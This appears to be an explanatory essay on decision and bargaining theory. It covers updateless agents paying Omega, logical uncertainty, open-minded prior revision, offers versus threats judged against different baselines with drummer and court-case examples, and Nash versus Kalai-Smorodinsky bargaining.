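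An agent might also stop because it doesn't value each extra payment equally. In another of Demski's examples, the agent starts with $500, Omega will come five times, and the agent wants to maximise the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails. This rule comes from the Nash bargaining solution, applied here to two versions of one agent. Demski returned to the idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025).

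| Times the agent pays | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses, although it knows no more on the third visit than on the first. An agent that added the two amounts instead of multiplying them would pay all five times.

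### Digits of π instead of coins

Demski then replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. Omega asks for $100 because the digit is, say, 1, and says that it would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been 0. Until the agent works out the digit, it may give each value even odds, just as it would with a coin it hasn't seen. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty.

Some people answer differently when the deal depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss. One of Demski's commenters would keep paying on a single coin toss but would probably never pay on a digit of π. A coin could have landed the other way with little else in the world changed, but a different digit of π would be a logical contradiction.

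The digit also makes Omega's prediction harder to define, according to a 2023 report by Martín Soto that a commenter quotes under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. To find out what the agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way, Omega can run the agent's decision procedure with a different observation as input. But if Omega tells a simulated agent that a digit is even when it is odd, the agent can calculate the digit and discover the lie. Omega would have to make that calculation give the wrong result, and nobody has a principled way to identify which part of the agent's thinking is that calculation. For 17 × 19, Omega would have to predict what the agent would do if it multiplied correctly and got something other than 323.

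Another commenter there tries to avoid impossible worlds. An agent cannot check a long calculation all at once, so when it seems to know that the digit is even, it might be a simulated agent that has been misled. Paying could then help the real agent, for whom the digit is odd. This turns a logical coin into an ordinary one, much as simulation gave an updateful agent a reason to pay in the original problem. But it works only if the agent could be wrong about the digit, which is hard to believe for a calculation as short as 17 × 19.

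### Revising the prior

All of these cases assume that the agent's prior covered the relevant possibilities from the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* points out that an agent cannot include every possible truth in its prior, even in theory. If it commits to a policy and then thinks of something its prior left out, conditioning won't help, because conditioning only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already recognised.

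*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes two ways an agent can respond when it becomes aware of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had known about the possibility. It then follows the policy that is best on that revised prior, as far as its past actions allow, but still doesn't condition on the events that made it aware of the possibility.

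They illustrate the difference with a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor swerves or drives straight, and Alice sees its move before choosing her own. A normal predictor foresees how she will respond and does whatever is best for itself. If she would drive straight regardless of its move, it swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when it drove straight, it drives straight and she gets −1. If they crash, she gets −10.

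At first Alice knows only about normal predictors, so her best policy is always to drive on. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy and drive on no matter what she would do. Let c be the probability she now thinks she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. On this revised prior, driving on is worth −10c, because she crashes into crazy predictors and gets 0 from normal ones. Swerving when the predictor drives on is worth −1 with either kind, so she should swerve if c is above 0.1.

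If she decides that c should have been 0.5, she swerves. If she decides it should have been 0.05, driving on is worth −0.5 on average and she sticks to her plan, even though she is now about to crash into a predictor that must be crazy. An updateful agent would swerve in both cases. An open-minded agent corrects a prior that left something out, but it still goes through with the bad outcomes that its policy accepted in order to get good ones.

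A normal predictor can exploit this by driving on when it foresees that doing so will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and his colleagues therefore consider a variant in which Alice returns to her original plan whenever revising it would make her exploitable. She would then always drive on, with an expected loss of 5 if c is 0.5. They prefer the exploitable version because it does better on the prior Alice now thinks she should have had.

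An open-minded agent also has to revise its prior about rival predictors. Suppose it has never thought of the rival until somebody mentions it after Omega has asked for $100. The agent has to decide what n should have been and pay only if that value is below 0.331. Anyone who wanted to stop the agent from paying could keep describing rivals until it had to take one seriously.

The result depends on how the agent chooses the revised prior, which Macé and colleagues leave open. Under reverse Bayesianism, one proposal they discuss, a new possibility shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Critics reply that it sometimes should, because learning that something is possible can be evidence about the others.

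Demski thinks agents should also revise their priors as they learn which prior they endorse. He imagines people building an AI system that follows UDT on the human prior. They have narrowed that prior to two candidates and can't tell which is right, but the system will be able to. If acting on an even mixture of the two would be a disaster according to the right one, the designers would want the system to find out which is right and use only that one. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, since we don't know exactly what our priors are or should be.

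A commenter replied that ordinary UDT can handle this, because a policy can include finding something out and acting on the answer. Demski agreed that it often can, but gave an example of how it can fail. An agent thinks it is equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will find out which before it acts. Filling its world with rainbows is worth 100 if it values rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies.

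| Policy | Each value applies only in the world where the agent has it | Each value applies in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever it turns out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

If each value applies only in the world where the agent holds it, the agent does best to make what it turns out to value. But suppose an agent that values rainbows also values the rainbows it would have made if it had valued puppies, and vice versa. The best policy according to the prior is then always to make rainbows, so an agent that discovers it values puppies still makes rainbows. Demski calls such values nosy neighbours.

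This is close to the bargain that Armstrong rejected, since the agent serves values that it might have had but doesn't. But this agent existed before it learned what it valued, so it could have committed to the deal in time. A limit based on when the agent could first commit therefore does not rule the deal out. Anyone who finds the result absurd has to object to the prior instead, or let the agent update on what it values.

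In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary last edited in May 2026, Demski describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. This description does not specify which changes to allow.

### Can an agent learn without losing the benefits of commitment?

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that every answer to this question involves a trade-off. He was responding to people who expected superintelligent AI systems to avoid conflict simply by being updateless. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can fit them better to the facts, but it may lose deals that required it to act the same way whatever the facts were. For example, an agent that learns a digit of π can use it in mathematics, but if it also uses the digit when Omega asks for money, it will refuse to pay and miss the reward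 it would have received if the digit had been different.

If the agent knew exactly where each piece of information would be useful, it could avoid the conflict. Soto imagines that the digit will matter only if a quiz host asks about it. The agent could then commit to using the digit on the quiz show and ignoring it when dealing with Omega. In practice, an agent rarely knows in advance which situations it will face or which facts will help.

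Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, so do its actions, and other parties can take advantage of this. Otherwise, the agent has settled the matter in advance, when it knew less.

DiGiovanni uses the game of chicken to show the danger of committing too early. If each driver starts out believing that the other will probably swerve, both commit to driving straight and they crash.

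Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Soto had described updatelessness as a fear of information. On his view, an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. When it learns something, it responds as its earlier self would have wanted, even if another response would be better for that situation taken alone. He also thought that learning something should leave a rational agent worse off only if another party deliberately punishes it for learning it, and that this party would lose by doing so.

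A simple case supports him. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 75% chance that a sign will tell it to press a red button for $5, and a 25% chance that the sign will say green. The best policy is to do what the sign says, so an agent that sees "green" presses green, though its prior favored red. It uses the information without changing its prior.

Soto accepted all this and said that he had exaggerated the fear of information for illustration. His concern is that the agent must use its prior to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns, and the prior may be wrong about the situations that matter most. He also knew of no convincing argument that agents with different priors would choose compatible policies. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent can use everything it knows, but it gives no reason to think that the agent's prior will lead it to use the right information.

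One of Soto's commenters proposed, as a compromise, that the agent should update on its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would pay when the trade depended on a coin toss and refuse when it depended on a digit of π or on 17 × 19, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that it would sometimes lose money to agents that don't update on their calculations either. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between calculations and observations. He also worries that other agents may not respect such a line, and may gain an advantage by making commitments before thinking them through.

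The compromise gives a plausible answer to Armstrong's arithmetic, but it doesn't help with Lizard World or with a coin that Omega reuses every week. In both of those cases, the agent ignores observations, not calculations.

In a comment on Demski's post, Soto wrote that an agent either updates, and risks losing out to anyone who exploits this, or doesn't, and is bound by its original prior forever. Demski answered that an agent that faces many similar requests can accept some and refuse others. Soto replied that it still can't do both with any single request. Both are right. The agent that pays Omega on two visits out of five gets part of what it could have gained after heads and keeps part of its money after tails, but on each visit it still has to choose which of the two to favour. To make that choice, it must decide how much a result that didn't happen should still count.

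## What baseline separates an offer from a threat?

An agent deciding how to answer a proposal should compare accepting it with what the other party would have done if it had believed that no deal was possible. The agent has a reason to be known for accepting such proposals if accepting is better, and for refusing them if accepting is worse. Courts and moral philosophers often use a different baseline, because they want to know what people owe each other.

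The wording of a proposal doesn't settle whether it is a threat. Berman (2002), in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, notes that a warning to do something unless the other person complies is equivalent to a promise to refrain if, and only if, she complies. A dealer may tell a collector that he will keep a painting unless she pays $100. A thief who has stolen a painting from her may say the same. In both cases she can pay for the painting or go without it, but only in the second would she have had it anyway.

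Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison. Once a proposal has arrived, an agent choosing at the act level compares the outcome of accepting with the outcome of refusing. But suppose the other party correctly predicts the answer and approaches only agents that would accept. An agent that would refuse then never receives a proposal, so an agent choosing at the policy level compares accepting with never being approached. In counterfactual blackmail, for example, paying is better than a market crash but worse than never hearing from the researcher.

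*Coercive Offers* describes how the philosopher Hillel Steiner used the same three quantities in 1975 to classify proposals.

| Kind of proposal | Ranking for the recipient |
|---|---|
| Offer | a > b = n |
| Threat | n > a > b |
| "Throffer", a mixture of the two | a > n > b |

*Coercive Offers* objects that a proposal can be an offer even if accepting it is worse than refusing. Someone who bids $10 for a painting that its owner values at $50 has still made an offer. Leaving bad offers aside, whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline n, and people often disagree about what n is.

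### The structure of extortion

Suppose a tenant works at home, and the man upstairs owns a drum kit. He can leave her alone, or he can say that he will play all month unless she pays him $70. If she refuses, he can still choose whether to play. A month of drumming is as bad for her as losing $100. He dislikes playing and would pay $10 to avoid it.

| What happens | Tenant | Drummer |
|---|---|---|
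| Default: he demands nothing and doesn't play | $0 | $0 |
| He makes the demand and she surrenders | −$70 | +$70 |
| He makes the demand, she resists, and he plays | −$100 | −$10 |
| He makes the demand, she resists, and he drops it | $0 | $0 |

This is extortion. The drummer does best if the tenant gives in, but giving in leaves her worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat would hurt both of them, and his only reason for making it is to get her money. She would be better off if he couldn't make her believe him.

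Ordinary bargaining contains threats too. A dealer haggling over a painting may threaten to walk out unless the buyer meets his price, even though he might lose a profitable sale. But if he walks out, the buyer is only back where she started. The drummer's threat is extortion because carrying it out would leave the tenant worse off than the default.

Now suppose the drummer enjoys playing and was going to play anyway. The tenant faces the same demand and the same possible outcomes as before, but the default is now a month of drumming, which is worth −$100 to her and $20 to him. If she pays him $70 to stop, she ends up $30 better off than the default and he ends up $50 better off, so the deal is now a trade rather than extortion.

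Many real disputes are partly about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet government thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. In a dispute over pay, a union may treat customary wages as the default, while the managers of a shrinking company may treat staying profitable as the default, which would mean paying less. Negotiators also try to move the default in their own favour. For example, an envoy may say he wants peace but cannot restrain his army, so that the other side will treat an invasion as the default.

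### What usually happens and what ought to happen

The philosopher Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) started much of the modern discussion. Kiener explains that Nozick used two baselines, the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. The two usually give the same result. People normally don't shoot those who refuse to hand over their wallets, and they are morally required not to, so a robber's demand is a threat by either baseline.

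In Nozick's best-known example, the two baselines give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat the slave or own him. In such cases, Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

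Under the same rule, the baseline can be the usual course of events. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* retells Nozick's case of a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20, and now says that the addict must also perform a disagreeable task. Here the usual sale is the baseline, and the supplier is threatening to withhold it. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, questions this with the example of a baker who suddenly raises the price of a loaf. His regular customers are worse off than usual, but he has made them a poor offer, not a threat.

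To compare these baselines with the ones based on what the proposer would otherwise do, suppose three drummers each demand $70 for a month's quiet. The first enjoys playing and has played every evening for years, as his lease allows. The second is just like him, except that his lease forbids playing. The third's lease allows playing, but he hates it and took it up a few weeks ago because he had heard that the tenant pays for quiet.

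| Question | Enjoys playing, lease allows it | Enjoys playing, lease forbids it | Plays only to be paid, lease allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would paying beat what usually happens? | yes: offer | yes: offer | yes: offer |
| Would paying beat what the lease requires? | yes: offer | no: threat | yes: offer |
| Would paying beat what he would do if he thought no deal was possible? | yes: offer | yes: offer | no: threat |
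| Would she do better if known to refuse? | no: offer | no: offer | yes: threat |

Suppose a man drums only so that a tenant will pay him to stop. His drumming is now what usually happens, so that is a poor baseline for judging whether he is making her an offer or a threat. She could instead compare his drumming with what the lease allows. That would identify a threat if he breaks the lease, but it wouldn't help if he annoys her within the rules.

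When the lease forbids drumming, the tenant is in a position like the slave's. She is entitled to quiet without paying, and if someone will enforce the lease, she should complain. If nobody will, refusing means a month of drumming, because this man would play whether or not she ever paid. Paying then leaves her $30 better off, though the lease still gives her a good reason to want the money back. As Kiener notes, Berman denies that a single idea of coercion can settle when interference is wrong, when pressure excuses someone, and when it invalidates consent.

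For these drummers, asking what the man would otherwise do gives the same answers as asking whether the tenant would be better off if known to refuse. But the two tests disagree when a gallery asks a buyer $100 for a picture frame worth $120 to her and would have asked only $80 if it had known she would refuse to pay more. The $100 price is an offer by the first test, because it leaves her $20 better off than if no deal had been possible. Yet she would gain $40 if the gallery knew she would refuse that price, so the second test makes it a threat. That test would count every high price that a tougher buyer could bring down as a threat.

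The two questions also give different answers for throffers, which combine a threat with an offer. Suppose the man who hates drumming says that he will buy the tenant's old bicycle for $50, and will play all month if she won't sell. She values the bicycle at $30. Refusing would leave her worse off than if no deal had been possible, so he has threatened her. But selling leaves her $20 better off than if he had never spoken, so being known to refuse would cost her $20. Her best policy, if he can recognise that she follows it, is to sell at a good price and ignore threats. He then has no reason to threaten to drum, but he still gains from buying the bicycle if he was willing to pay $50 for it.

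### Contrived threats

Courts need to distinguish offers from threats because they sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement that one party obtained by threatening to do something lawful. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes that such a threat is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the speaker would not have taken the threatened action if making threats had been impossible. If the speaker would have taken the action anyway, the statement is an uncontrived warning, and the other person is better off hearing it.

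Elhauge applies the test to *Alaska Packers' Association v Domenico*, which an American appeals court decided in 1902. Fishermen had agreed in San Francisco to fish in Alaska for $50 each for the season, plus two cents a salmon. Once there, they said they would stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had put $150,000 into a cannery and couldn't find replacements before the short season ended, so it agreed. The court refused to enforce the increase.

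According to the court, the fishermen had no valid reason to stop. If they had stopped, they would have lost their wages, had to pay for the journey home and risked being sued. Elhauge infers that if they had been unable to threaten the company, they would have kept fishing for $50, so their threat was contrived.

He then supposes that another firm in Alaska had offered the men $90, and that they had no money the company could recover in court. They would have left even if they could not have asked the company for more. Telling the company about the offer gives it a chance to keep its crew for $100. The men get $10 more than the other firm would have paid, and the company prefers paying $100 to losing them. A court that refused to enforce this increase would hurt both sides.

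Elhauge argues for the test from an earlier point of view, as policy-level choice does. If courts enforced wage increases won by contrived threats, the company would foresee them when it hired the men, and would offer lower wages or not build the cannery, which would make the men's work less valuable. So before they sign, the fishermen also have a reason to want a rule against such threats, even though they would profit from breaking it once they are in Alaska.

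The Affordable Care Act contained both kinds of threat. It required American states to expand Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, or lose both the new federal money for the expansion and the money they already received for the existing programme. Elhauge argues that Congress preferred the existing programme to none, so it would have kept funding it even if it could not set the condition. The threat to existing funding was therefore contrived. But Congress wanted to spend the new money only on the expansion, so the threat to withhold that money was a warning. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the threat to existing funds and let the other stand.

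Elhauge's test doesn't depend on why someone speaks. *Coercion* discusses Nozick's example of an employer who announces that he will close his business if the workers elect a union. If he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to influence the vote, he is making a threat. If he sincerely prefers to close and announces it in the hope of changing the result, he is giving a warning on Elhauge's test, though the handout marks this version as disputed. If he had no independent reason to close, that would be evidence of a threat, but only because it suggests that he would otherwise have stayed open.

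A contrived threat need not be a bluff. The drummer who hates playing would lose $10 by playing for a month, so the tenant may doubt that he will do it. But Elhauge notes that people can carry out threats in stages. An evening's drumming costs this man only about 33 cents, and each evening he can hope that she will pay him $70 the next day. He may also play to save face, or to build a reputation that will help him with the next tenant. Even a small chance of a great enough harm can make someone give in, as in Elhauge's example of a gunman who has a 1% chance of shooting.

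He disagrees with Nozick about wrongful acts that would happen anyway. If the law stops the victim from buying off the wrongdoer, he argues, the wrong takes place and both parties lose. The better remedy is a heavier penalty for the wrong itself. On his test, the slave owner who would otherwise have carried out tomorrow's beating has given a warning. This classification doesn't settle whether the owner may beat anyone, but it does explain why the slave may have nothing to gain from a policy of refusing.

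### If the parties had never met

Contractarians try to ground moral or political obligations in agreements that rational people would make. In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) writes that he and other contractarians agree that nobody could rationally comply with a division of the gains from cooperation that leaves them worse off, but disagree about the baseline for "worse off". Gauthier and others use non-interaction, meaning how things would have been if the negotiators had never met. Viminitz uses what would happen if they failed to reach an agreement. He adds that the difference between these baselines is often a matter of life and death.

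The two baselines can give opposite results, as in a robbery. If the victim had never met the robber, he would have kept his wallet and his life, so handing over the wallet leaves him worse off on the non-interaction baseline. Viminitz's baseline is what happens without an agreement. The victim may then lose both, so handing over the wallet leaves him better off.

The drummer examples show how these baselines differ from the one based on what would have happened if no deal had seemed possible. Two of the drummers have leases that allow them to play. For these two, we assume that if the tenant and the drummer had never met, someone quiet would live upstairs. The figures show the tenant's position on each baseline, and she loses $70 if she pays.

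| Baseline | He enjoys playing | He plays only to be paid |
|---|---|---|
| They had never met | $0 | $0 |
| They fail to agree, and he plays | −$100 | −$100 |
| He believed from the start that no deal was possible | −$100 | $0 |

If the man enjoys playing, paying looks like a loss against the non-interaction baseline, although refusing would cost the tenant another $30 and would not have kept him quiet. If he plays only to be paid, paying looks like a gain against the no-agreement baseline, but he would never have started if he had expected her to refuse. Neither baseline is reliable for choosing a policy, because neither accounts for how his behaviour depends on hers. Viminitz's baseline does show what refusing will cost her once he is sure to carry out his threat.

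The non-interaction baseline has the advantage of not rewarding people for making others need them. Kiener reports the philosopher David Zimmerman's argument that an offer can be coercive if the proposer is keeping the recipient out of a better situation. His example is someone who offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. Taking the job is better for the worker than no agreement, which would leave him with no job, but probably not better than never having met this employer.

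The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a baseline close to Gauthier's. According to *Coercion* (2026), a companion handout, he compared a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. On this baseline, the baker's more expensive loaf is still an offer. But Frankfurt also thought that refusing to help can be a threat when the proposer has someone in his power. This requires that the recipient can't readily get what she needs elsewhere, that she would suffer badly without it, and that the price is unfair. The drug supplier who demands a beating in return for an addict's dose meets all three conditions. The third brings a judgement about fair prices back into the definition, which makes the definition more useful for assigning blame than for forecasting what the supplier would otherwise have done.

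### Making trouble in order to be paid to stop

A baseline that depends on someone's behaviour gives him a reason to change that behaviour in advance. Suppose the man who hates drumming joins a band that fines its members $30 if they miss a month's practice. Playing costs him $10 and not playing now costs him $30, so when he asks for his $70, he can truthfully say that he will play unless she pays. If she pays, he keeps $40 after the fine.

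Elhauge describes the same trick in contracts. A supplier can run up debts so that a court could recover little from him if he broke the contract, or he can let his costs rise until performing it becomes unprofitable. The economist Thomas Schelling counted a statement as a warning if, just before making it, the speaker already had an interest in doing what he described. The man in the band gives a warning by that definition. Elhauge goes back further and asks what would have happened if no threat had ever been possible. The man would not have joined the band, so his threat is contrived by Elhauge's test. Some courts have similarly required a party seeking better terms to have a reason outside its own control.

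The tenant can use an earlier baseline to work out which policy would have been best, but that doesn't change what the man has already done. If she moves in after he has joined the band, refusing costs her $100 and paying costs her $70. A policy of refusing helps her only if he could have foreseen it before joining, or if other people will predict her answer in the future.

Sometimes the change happens without anyone planning it. Suppose photographers earn extra money by selling embarrassing pictures back to the couples in them. Those who happen to work where lovers meet earn enough to continue, and the rest leave the trade. Each remaining photographer might honestly say that he would have taken the same pictures even if he had known this couple would refuse to pay. But if no couple ever paid, fewer photographers would work in such places. We miss this effect if we ask only what one photographer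 would otherwise have done. A couple whose refusal affects only their own case might still do best to pay, even though couples as a group would do better if none of them paid.

It can also be hard to find out what someone would have done. The Alaska fishermen said they wanted more money because the company had given them defective nets. The court found otherwise, but Elhauge acknowledges that some scholars dispute its account of the facts. If the nets were bad enough, the men might have stopped work anyway, and the same demand would have been a warning. In contract cases, American courts look for an "objectively demonstrable reason" for changing the terms, such as a better offer from another employer or a 17% rise in costs. The tenant can look for similar evidence, such as whether the man played the drums where he lived before.

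Suppose she can't tell whether he enjoys playing. She thinks there is a probability g that he does and would play even if he expected no payment. Otherwise, he will play only if he expects her to pay. If he can foresee her answer, a policy of paying costs her $70 in either case. A policy of refusing costs her $100 if he enjoys playing and nothing if he doesn't, an average of $100g, so refusing is better if g is below 0.7. When g is 0.5, refusing costs an average of $50. If she could tell the two kinds of man apart and pay only the one who enjoys playing, her average cost would fall to $35.

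A person making a threat may not be sure what he would otherwise have done. Elhauge treats a threat as contrived if it overstates the chance that the act would have happened anyway. In *Wolf v Marlton Corp*, a couple had agreed to buy a house from a developer but then decided to divorce. They threatened to resell it to a deliberately undesirable buyer unless he released them and returned their deposit. Such a buyer might have turned up anyway, but the couple were threatening to make sure of it. If they had truthfully told the developer that there was an even chance of such a sale, he could have decided whether avoiding that chance was worth the deposit. Similarly, if a drummer admits that there is an 80% chance he would have played anyway, the tenant faces an expected loss of $80 and does well to pay $70 to avoid it.

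The tenant's policy affects what she can learn. If the man knows that she refuses to pay and she hears drumming anyway, she can conclude that he enjoys it. She would then gain $30 by paying him to stop. But if she pays whenever she hears drums, a man who hates playing will also start. If he knows that she refuses and she hears nothing, she can't tell whether her policy kept him quiet or he never meant to play.

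## Do agreements that nobody proposes affect how a bargain is split?

An agreement that nobody proposes affects how two parties split their gains if one of them would turn to it after a refusal. The same is true of other outcomes that never happen, such as leaving the talks or carrying out a threat. If neither party would turn to an outcome, there is little reason for it to affect the split, although it can under one well-known bargaining rule.

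The tenant and the drummers needed a baseline to decide how to answer a demand. Bargaining theorists also use a baseline, called the disagreement point, but mainly to work out how much each party will get.

### Nash's bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two highly rational people who are equally good at bargaining and know each other's tastes. Neither can affect the other without the other's consent, so threats play no part. He represented each possible agreement by a pair of utilities, one for each person. Feasible agreements include lotteries, so if the two can agree on either of two outcomes, they can also agree to toss a coin between them. Another pair of utilities is the disagreement point.

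Suppose the parties can divide 10 units of utility in any way they like, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the feasible agreements are all the pairs that add up to 10 or less, with neither number below zero. Nash looked for a rule that would pick one agreement from any such problem. Utility scales have no natural unit, so the choice must not depend on the units. He also imposed three conditions:

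- **Efficiency.** No other feasible agreement is better for both parties.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some feasible agreements become impossible, but the one the rule picked is still possible, the rule still picks it.

Only one rule meets all of these conditions. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains,

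(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. In the example the product is u₁ × (10 − u₁), which is largest at (5, 5).

To prove this for any feasible set, Nash rescales the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party 1. No feasible agreement can then give the parties more than 2 in total. If one did, a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally gave that agreement would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric one in which the parties share up to 2 units. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution for the larger set is (1, 1), and by independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is also the solution for the original set. The larger set can include agreements that the parties could never reach, so the proof depends on the claim that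 such agreements make no difference.

The rule doesn't always produce equal gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other swap gives a higher product of gains than 60. If those utilities were dollar values and the two could also pay each other, Bill would keep the ball, which is worth more to him than to Jack. The total gain would be $18, and each would get $9.

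### Removing agreements that nobody would choose

Suppose a new regulation forbids any agreement that gives party 2 more than 5 of the 10 units. The parties can still agree on (5, 5), so Nash's rule still picks it.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of conditions leads to a rule that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gains, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's maximum gain is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. Before the regulation, each party could get at most 10, and the rule gives each 5. Afterwards, party 1 could still get 10 but party 2 could get only 5, so each gets two thirds of its own maximum, which is about 6.67 for party 1 and 3.33 for party 2.

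Nash defends his answer by imagining that the parties restrict themselves. If they would settle on (5, 5) when every division was possible, they should be willing to agree beforehand not to consider any division that gives party 2 more than 5. This excludes nothing they would have chosen, and it leaves them with the same options as the regulation does.

This argument assumes that the reasons for choosing (5, 5) don't depend on the agreements they rule out. Someone who favours the other rule can deny this and say that (5, 5) was fair because each party gave up half of what it might have had. Under the regulation, (5, 5) gives party 2 everything she could hope for and party 1 only half, so that reason no longer applies.

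Another advantage of Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is that better opportunities for party 2 don't reduce her share, as long as party 1's maximum stays the same. Under Nash's rule, better opportunities can reduce her share. Suppose the parties discover an agreement worth 10 to party 1 and 4 to party 2 while the regulation is still in force.

| Feasible agreements | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
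| Any division of 10 units | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Party 2 limited to 5 | (5, 5) | (6.67, 3.33) |
| Party 2 limited to 5, with (10, 4) also possible | (10, 4) | (8.57, 4.29) |

Whatever party 1 gets, party 2 can now get at least as much as before, and sometimes more. But Nash's rule cuts party 2's share from 5 to 4, while the other rule raises it from 3.33 to 4.29.

A defender of Nash can reply that moving from (5, 5) to (10, 4) doubles party 1's gain and reduces party 2's by only a fifth. If each party insisted on a different one of these agreements, party 1 would have more reason to hold out. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes how John Harsanyi used an older principle of this kind to decide who gives way when two demands conflict. The principle selects the demand with the larger product of gains, which leads to Nash's rule.

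The two rules also give the parties different reasons to change which agreements are possible. If party 1 expects an arbitrator to use Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, he would give as much as 1.67 units to have the regulation passed, even though nobody was going to propose the agreements it forbids. Under Nash's rule, he would gain nothing from the regulation.

### Taking turns to make offers

One way to choose between the rules is to ask what would happen if the parties haggled. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one model they want to agree because delay makes a deal worth less to them, and in the other because each refusal might end the talks. As these pressures become very small, the result in both models approaches Nash's solution.

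Suppose party 1 makes the first offer and each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement by a tenth, so that a unit in the next round is worth δ = 0.9 units now. Let x be what a party gets when it makes the offer. The other party could refuse and get x in the next round by making an offer of its own, which is worth δx now. The first party therefore offers exactly δx, so

10 − x = δx, and x = 10 / (1 + δ)

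With δ = 0.9, party 1 proposes to keep 5.26 and give party 2 4.74. Party 2 accepts at once, so she never makes a counter-offer. But party 1 offers her 4.74 only because she could have refused and asked for 5.26 in the next round. If each round of delay reduced the value of a share by only 1%, party 1 would keep about 5.03 and party 2 would get about 4.97.

The regulation limits party 2's counter-offer to 5. Party 1 then has to offer her only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, about a quarter of a unit less than she would get without the regulation. If each round of delay reduces the value of a share by only 1%, he has to offer her 4.95, and she loses only about 0.02. As the loss from delay shrinks, the splits with and without the regulation both approach (5, 5). Removing the divisions that gave party 2 much more than 5 makes no difference, because she would not have proposed them even after refusing an offer.

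Other procedures give those divisions a role. Binmore and colleagues describe one that Hervé Moulin designed to produce Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. Each party names a probability, and whoever names the higher one makes the first proposal. The other party may reject it and make a counter-proposal. If the first party accepts the counter-proposal, a lottery puts it into effect with the probability the first party named. Otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs.

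A party that rejects the first proposal can ask for the best agreement it could get, and has some chance of getting it. Under the regulation, if that chance is two thirds, party 2 could ask for 5 and expect 3.33 on average, while party 1, if it were the one rejecting, could ask for 10 and expect 6.67. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the parties these same shares. The extreme agreements affect the split because a party would propose them after a refusal. However, Binmore and colleagues doubt that auctioning the right to go first counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

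People may also respond to agreements that have no effect in either model. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2017), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, tested whether bargainers favour an agreement because it lies between two others, or because it is better than another on the list. Both effects seemed more likely when no agreement gave the parties equal payoffs and the favoured one was the least unequal. So people may violate independence of irrelevant alternatives when they bargain, though perhaps less often in cases like this one, where they can split the gains equally.

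### An offer from someone else

Now suppose there is no regulation, but party 2 could leave and get 3 units from someone else. Party 1 would then get nothing. Economists have often treated such an alternative, called an outside option, as party 2's disagreement payoff. The disagreement point is then (0, 3), which leaves 7 units of gains from trade. Nash's rule splits them equally, so party 1 gets 3.5 and party 2 gets 6.5.

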